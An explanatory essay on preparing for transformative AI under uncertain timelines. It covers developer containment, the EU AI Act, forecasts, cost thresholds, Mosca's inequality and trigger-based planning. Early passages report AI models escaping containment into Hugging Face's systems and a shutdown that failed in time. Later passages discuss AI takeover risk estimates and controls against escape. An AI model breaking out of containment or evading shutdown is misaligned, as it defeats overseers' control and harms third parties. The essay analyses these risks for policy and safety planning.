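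In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the resulting controls. Training now runs without internet access, behind a restricted workspace for each task, a virtual machine and a barrier around the computing cluster. OpenAI also has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out, so that engineers can find gaps first.

Several barriers are safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each of three barriers fails once in 20 attempts and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 8,000 attempts. If two of them always fail together because of a shared flaw, the rate is once in 400. After September, OpenAI added blocking at two independent layers, which makes a shared flaw less likely.

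OpenAI's central system, Control Room, can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It cuts the model off at the servers that run it, so it works even if a researcher's program lacks a stop function. This directly addresses the failed shutdown. But the 35 seconds begin when someone or something gives the order, and most of September's delay came after a person had seen the alert, so the faster shutdown will not help if staff hesitate to order it.

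### Whether responding to failure was enough

OpenAI's changes were quick and addressed real weaknesses, which is the best argument for preparing by responding to incidents. Each incident gave engineers a specific fault to repair, so they didn't have to guess which barrier would fail. The Y2K repairs showed how expensive it can be to check everything for a fault that turns out to be rare. However, responding to incidents depends on the first failure being small enough to recover from, which is why even Quiggin would have repaired critical systems before 2000.

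Companies also have a reason to wait for failures because monitoring uses computing power that could go to research. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the work it monitors. If that applied to all of the company's computing, it would lose the equivalent of 61 days of research a year, compared with 25 days for the two pauses combined. Both figures overstate the lost research, because monitoring and the pauses covered only part of the company's work, but they suggest that a developer counting only its own lost time could prefer occasional pauses to constant monitoring. The comparison changes once it includes the harm to companies such as Hugging Face and the chance of a much worse escape.

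### What each approach can reach

The July incident involved a model that OpenAI was not planning to sell. The AI Act's high-risk duties would not have applied to it, because they cover systems that companies put on the market or into use. The AI Security Institute mainly tests models before release, so it may never receive a model that does not reach that stage. Only OpenAI's own controls were in place to keep the model from reaching the internet. Preparation aimed at finished products can miss dangers that arise during development, even if the rules and tests work well.

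The approaches also differ in how quickly they can change and whom they bind:

| | AI Act's high-risk duties | AI Security Institute | OpenAI's new containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to build** | Over five years since the proposal, and not yet in force | A little over two years to reach 100 technical staff | About four months from the July incident to the November account |
| **Time to change course** | Eight months for the amendment | No new law needed | Weeks |
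| **Who has to comply** | Every company selling or using such systems in the EU | Nobody | OpenAI's staff |
| **Who can abandon it** | Parliament and the Council together | The British government | OpenAI |

Preparations that are easy to change are also easy to drop. OpenAI rebuilt its controls within months, but could relax them as quickly if a competitor pulled ahead. A company can't relax controls that the AI Act requires, though it can lobby to delay the requirements again. This is a reason to turn a developer's practices into law once they have been shown to work, so that lawmakers don't have to guess.

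Detailed rules also need people who can write the standards and check companies' work. The EU set its deadlines in 2024, before the standards were finished or all the national bodies were in place. In the amendment, Parliament and the Council called for the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, to have enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Britain hired its experts first. If the EU had done the same and set the deadlines once the standards were nearly finished, companies would have had less work to redo. But without a legal deadline, standards bodies and governments might have moved even more slowly, and companies would have had little reason to start.

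## How much to prepare when the arrival date is unknown

A company that adopts a technology late mostly loses its own money. When a safety institution is unready, others bear most of the loss, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. The institution therefore has to consider harm to others when deciding how much to prepare, though its officials get little credit for preventing it.

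Some of that harm may be permanent. A company can replace bad software, but nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded it. Money spent on preparation can also be impossible to recover, so the case for acting early depends on how much permanent harm a delay would cause.

A safety institution may also be unable to copy an early mover in time. AT&T had years to study Digital's troubles with XCON before building its own system. Downloadable AI models, however, recently caught up with closed models' hacking ability within months, while the AI Security Institute took over two years to build its technical staff. An agency that started hiring only after seeing how others coped with a new ability would not be ready until long after the ability had spread.

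### What forecasters expected in 2026

An AI timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Forecasters often give a single year, which leaves out most of what they believe. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that because well-informed people disagree so much about the date, a reasonable person should spread the probability over many years. Ord's forecast from earlier in 2026 has a median of 2038, with a 10 percent chance of arrival within three years, about a 20 percent chance within five, and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than a century.

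Ord also reports the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo's median was 2030. His single most likely year was 2028, but he saw only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then, so someone who heard only "2028" would have badly misunderstood his forecast.

Other experts expect a much longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median of 2047.

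These forecasts are for different events, so the dates are only roughly comparable:

| Forecast | Event | Chance of early arrival | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, earlier in 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 10% within three years | 2038 |
| Kokotajlo, as reported by Ord | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 27% by 2028 | 2030 |
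| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 25% by 2039, if it happens before 2100 | 2050, on the same condition |

### The November 2026 updates

Kokotajlo's forecast is already out of date. In early November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the speed-up. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo, who is one of the group, had the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, and even that version had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

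The group now estimates a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It also expects that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will become so good at AI research during 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

The group's earlier updates had been less dramatic. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed. An institution that set its budget by the August figures would have had to reconsider it within three months.

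Whether the November jump was justified depends on how quickly automated AI research would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and METR did not measure this. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields before it could outperform experts there, and collecting that data could take years. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly found the report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

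An institution should therefore ask which event it is preparing for. The November evidence is directly relevant to controlling AI systems inside developers' laboratories, where AI already does much of the work. It is less informative about when AI will transform medicine or the job market.

The most prominent warning that month came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

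In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead without precautions. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. He put the three-year takeover risk near 50 percent if developers take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). He was speaking as a private citizen.

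These figures give the chance of a takeover, not an arrival date. A takeover requires both that powerful AI arrives and that people lose control of it, so arrival must be at least as likely as a takeover.

There is little reason to defer to any group of AGI forecasters. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of experts and judged none of them especially reliable. In recent years, every group had shortened its estimates of when AGI will arrive.

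### A threshold for acting now

An institution can often decide whether to start preparing without settling who is right about the arrival date. Suppose a measure costs $C$ and takes $T$ years to build. Let $p$ be the probability that transformative AI arrives within those $T$ years, and $L$ the loss that starting now would avoid if it did. If AI arrives later, assume the institution would have enough warning to build the measure in time.

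By the simple test from the opening section, and ignoring anything it might have to pay later, the institution should start now when the expected loss from being unready exceeds the cost:

$$pL > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

The test uses the probability that the technology will arrive within the lead time, so it depends on how much probability a forecaster puts on the next few years, not on the forecaster's median date.

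With a lead time of three years and an avoidable loss of 2,000 (in millions of any currency), a measure costing 100 has a threshold of $100/2{,}000 = 5$ percent, and one costing 500 has a threshold of 25 percent. The expert panel did not give a three-year figure, but its answers imply about a 20 percent chance by 2039 ($0.8 \times 0.25$). Spread evenly, that is between 4 and 5 percent over three years.

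| Measure | Threshold | Panel (4–5%) | Ord (10%) | Kokotajlo, before November (27%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Costs 100** | 5% | Just short | Start now | Start now |
| **Costs 500** | 25% | Wait | Wait | Start now |

Ord's and Kokotajlo's median arrival dates were eight years apart, yet they agree on the cheaper measure. They disagree on the expensive one, where the choice depends on timelines.

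An institution that doesn't know whom to believe can average the forecasts. The equally weighted average of the three columns is about 14 percent, enough to justify the cheap measure but not the expensive one. If the November range of 35 to 65 percent replaces Kokotajlo's old figure, the average rises to between 17 and 27 percent, which is near the threshold for the expensive measure. The November range covers only the period before 2028, so the group's three-year figure must be at least as high.

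### Corrections to the threshold

The loss of 2,000 is a guess. If the true figure is equally likely to be 200 or 20,000, the average is 10,100, and the threshold for the expensive measure falls from 25 percent to about 5 percent, nearly all because of the larger figure. If the estimate includes even a small chance of an enormous catastrophe, almost every measure passes, and the test no longer helps to choose between them. An institution with a limited staff would then do better to rank its options by the loss each is likely to avoid per person it needs.

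A measure may also fail. If it works with probability $q$, the threshold becomes $C/(qL)$. A measure that costs 100 and has a one-in-four chance of working needs an arrival probability of 20 percent, which is higher than Ord's forecast. Christiano thinks no single current approach to keeping superintelligence under control has better than even odds of success. If he is right, the threshold for funding any one of them is at least double what it would be if the approach were certain to work.

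The threshold is also lower because an institution that waits will probably have to pay for the measure eventually. On Ord's forecast, waiting on the expensive measure has an expected loss of 200, plus a 0.9 chance of having to pay for it later. If that later payment is worth more than about 333 in today's money, two-thirds of the original cost, waiting is more expensive than starting now.

Measures that are useless until finished pose the most awkward problem. Starting a three-year project today may not help at all if AI arrives in the second year. Compared with starting a year later, it helps only if AI arrives in the fourth year. Ord's figures imply about a 5 percent chance of that, since the cumulative chance of arrival rises from 10 percent after three years to about 20 percent after five. The expected loss from waiting a year is therefore about 100.

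Ignoring interest, waiting a year saves money only if that year's news leads the institution to cancel the project. Cancelling saves 500, so waiting is justified only if the chance of cancelling is above 20 percent. By this calculation, someone with Ord's forecast might well start the expensive measure now, although they would wait under the simple threshold.

The result depends on how much an institution can expect to learn in a year. Ord warns against waiting for certainty, because the uncertainty is unlikely to clear up until the events arrive. The large changes in forecasts over a few months in 2026 partly contradict this. But the forecasts moved towards earlier arrival, so they would not have given anyone a reason to cancel preparations.

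### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers faced the same problem with quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic, and nobody knows when one will exist. Attackers can already copy encrypted messages and store them until they can read them.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple check. Let $x$ be the number of years that data must stay secret, $y$ the number of years needed to switch to safer encryption, and $z$ the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old kind. An organization is in trouble if

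$$x + y > z.$$

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years and needs seven years to change its encryption systems. A record encrypted the old way just before the switch must stay secret until year 27, so a quantum computer that arrives any time before then will expose some records. If the hospital's director expects quantum computers in 15 years, the hospital is already late by that estimate, even though 15 years might feel like plenty of time.

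The inequality treats $z$ as known. It isn't, so the threshold test applies again, with $p$ as the probability that $z$ is less than $x + y$. Because the data must stay secret, the relevant period is 27 years instead of seven. Governments acted on this reasoning before anyone had built a quantum computer that could break current encryption. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for encryption that resists quantum computers, and in 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to finish switching by 2035.

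AI has an equivalent of $x$ wherever a mistake made today can do harm later. Christiano's argument for stronger security at AI developers is an example. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, because a rival that stole them could race ahead if the developers later slowed down for safety. He thinks fixing the security would take months, possibly six to 12, and admitted that few people share his view.

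If a stolen algorithm stays valuable for a year and security repairs take six to 12 months, superintelligence arriving within 18 to 24 months would leave developers exposed. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that it arrives in the first 12 months alone. Improving security is therefore urgent even for people who think that chance is much lower.

The comparison with encryption holds for the timing but less well for the remedy. Cryptographers could spend years designing replacements and trying to break them before anyone had to rely on them, so a hospital now knows what to install. AI developers know how to improve security, but there is no agreed method for controlling a system much more capable than its makers, so $y$ is unknown for that problem.

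### Radical optionality

When nobody knows the remedy, one option is to build the ability to respond without committing to a particular response. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, call on governments to do this on a very large scale.

The argument for preparing early has four premises. Transformative AI could realistically arrive within ten years. Nobody can say with confidence what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, because agencies have to recruit scarce specialists, set up secure testing and obtain flexible legal powers. An agency that starts only when the danger is obvious will therefore probably be too late.

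Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should build capacity now and put off detailed rules. They want developers to report safety information to a government office, and they want governments to protect employees who warn of serious risks, fund testing better, and set pay and hiring rules that can attract experts. They consider the burden on companies small. Under a reporting rule that the US government proposed and later abandoned, about five developers would each have had to send an email every few months.

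The case for putting off detailed rules rests on lawmakers' poor record of predicting technology. In 1992, US legislators passed a law to regulate home taping, and personal computers soon made most of the law obsolete. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained the base version of a leading model in a final run that apparently cost under $6 million. The EU's AI Act also supports waiting, since it set deadlines for high-risk systems before the standards or all the supervisors were ready.

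Winter and Bullock's argument about money is less convincing. They write that governments should spend almost without limit, because even a 5 percent chance of some positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. That depends on how big the effect is. Suppose transformative AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving soon and causing a loss of $10 trillion, and a $50 million program has a 5 percent chance of working. If success prevents the whole loss, the program is worth $50 billion, a thousand times its cost. If success prevents only a thousandth of the loss, the program is worth $50 million and breaks even.

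### Objections to deferring the rules

Libertarian critics worry that an agency with the power to regulate will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock agree that the danger is real but think legislators can supervise the agencies, and they point out that most of their proposals only involve gathering information or hiring people. They left wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to punish opponents. The critics' worry applies more to reporting rules, which a later government could expand, than to testing teams.

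Supporters of stricter regulation object too, and some want a licensing system under which companies could develop only systems already proven safe. Winter and Bullock reply that such rules might do more harm than good and have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They allow that substantive rules may become necessary once transformative AI is imminent, but rules can take years to put in place. The EU's high-risk duties are still not in force more than five years after the Commission proposed them, so a government that starts drafting when it sees danger might finish long after the danger arrives. If AI could outperform experts before 2028, deferring rules looks much riskier than it did when Winter and Bullock published their essay in April 2026.

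Capacity can also decay. One reader of Bullock (2026), which presents a shorter version of the argument, noted that a US Supreme Court ruling of June 29, 2026 ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which had handled much technology regulation. If each new president can replace an agency's leaders, its experts may leave, and the agency may lose its ability to regulate competently. Another reader agreed with building capacity first but thought the harder problem would be deciding when to use it.

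### Triggers and the Thames

A government can make part of that decision in advance. Winter and Bullock recommend if-then commitments, which are rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. FreshDirect similarly planned to consider expanding only once its plant reached 70 percent of capacity.

A well-known public example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which Britain's Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London and its surroundings from tidal flooding. Nobody knew how fast the sea would rise, so the agency risked wasting a great deal of money if it built for the worst case at once, or leaving the city exposed if it built for a moderate one. The plan therefore sets out several sequences of works for different rates of sea-level rise. The agency tracks indicators such as sea level and the condition of the barriers, and regularly reviews the plan to decide whether to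 bring works forward or change course.

Setting the trigger early enough is the difficult part. Suppose, with invented figures, that a barrier is safe until the sea has risen 50 centimeters, and that replacing it takes 25 years. If the sea rises one centimeter a year, work has to start once it has risen 25 centimeters. If it rises two centimeters a year, work has to start immediately. The trigger should therefore be the danger level minus the change expected during the lead time, and it has to be recalculated when the rate changes. In 2023 the agency brought forward the deadline for raising some of the defenses by 15 years, to 2050.

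AI can change far more within a lead time. METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, in hours of human work. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues cut Kokotajlo's estimate of that length's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Suppose a government wants to be ready for AI that can complete 1,000-hour tasks, and its preparations take two years. If the length doubles every 5.5 months, it grows about 21-fold in that time, so the government has to start when models can complete tasks of about 49 hours. If it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold, and the government has to start at about 16 hours, which is two-thirds lower.

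The measurements can also jump. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on April 20, 2026, the longest tasks that any tested model could complete 80 percent of the time took people 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected that figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed three hours and six minutes. A trigger set at three hours would have gone off within 18 days of the survey's start, with no gradual rise beforehand.

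Triggers work best when an institution has already done the slow part of the preparation. Return to the measure costing 500, with a three-year lead time and an avoidable loss of 2,000, and suppose the chance of arrival within that time is 20 percent. Building everything now loses 100 on average ($0.2 \times 2{,}000 - 500$). Now suppose the institution can spend 50 on recruiting a core team and preparing the legal powers, and finish the rest quickly for 450 when a trigger goes off. Suppose also that the trigger gives enough warning in 60 percent of the cases where AI arrives, and goes off falsely in 10 percent of the others. The staged plan is worth

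$$0.2 \times 0.6 \times (2{,}000 - 450) - 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 450 - 50 = 100.$$

The staged plan is 200 better than building everything at once, even though it fails in four out of ten real cases. It would be worth nothing if the trigger gave enough warning in only about 28 percent of them. The plan's value therefore depends heavily on the quality of the measurements, and governments currently rely on developers for much of the data. That strengthens the case for the reporting rules that Winter and Bullock propose.

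An institution could also decide in advance what would lead it to scale down, such as several years without progress on agreed measures. Officials who cut a program under such a rule would be less likely to be blamed. In 1999, for example, governments could have announced that they would end Y2K checks on ordinary office systems if the new financial year began with few failures.

### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

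Even with a well-designed trigger, an organization still has to decide how to divide staff between work that pays off within two years and work that takes ten. Ord recommends doing both. In Ord's view, governments, universities and charities should hedge against early arrival, and put somewhat more into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. But Ord thinks people already working on AI safety may be doing too little to prepare for later arrival. Some of the most valuable projects, such as founding a research field or training students, take five years or more to pay off.

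Ord gives the example of a book that needs five years to have an effect. With a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value, so the risk of being too late is a poor reason to abandon it. A project that takes longer to have an effect must also remain useful as the world changes. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field and different people will be in government, so Ord advises against plans that depend heavily on today's conditions.

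The usual reply is that most people should still concentrate on early arrival. Few people are working on it, the danger is probably greater because there is less time to prepare, and planners can make better guesses about a world that looks like today's. Work aimed at early arrival also tends to stay useful if AI comes late, whereas a ten-year training program would not help anyone in 2028. If AI arrives late, there will be time to switch.

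How far this reply goes depends on the probability of early arrival and on how much more an hour of work achieves if AI does come early. Suppose that each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, so that returns diminish. The best share for early arrival is then

$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1 - p)},$$

where $p$ is the chance of early arrival and $m$ is how many times more valuable the work is in that case. With Ord's 20 percent chance within five years and work that is twice as valuable, a third of the effort should go to early arrival. If the work is ten times as valuable, the share is 71 percent. With a 50 percent chance and work that is twice as valuable, it is two-thirds. Someone who accepts the November forecasts can therefore agree with all of Ord's reasoning and still think that most people should concentrate on the next few years.

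The weakest part of the reply is its claim that there will be time to switch later, because some work cannot be hurried. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. A government that needs such people in 2036 would have to start training some of them now. One person can reasonably prepare only for early arrival, but an institution with a hundred staff can assign most of them to that and still run a training program.
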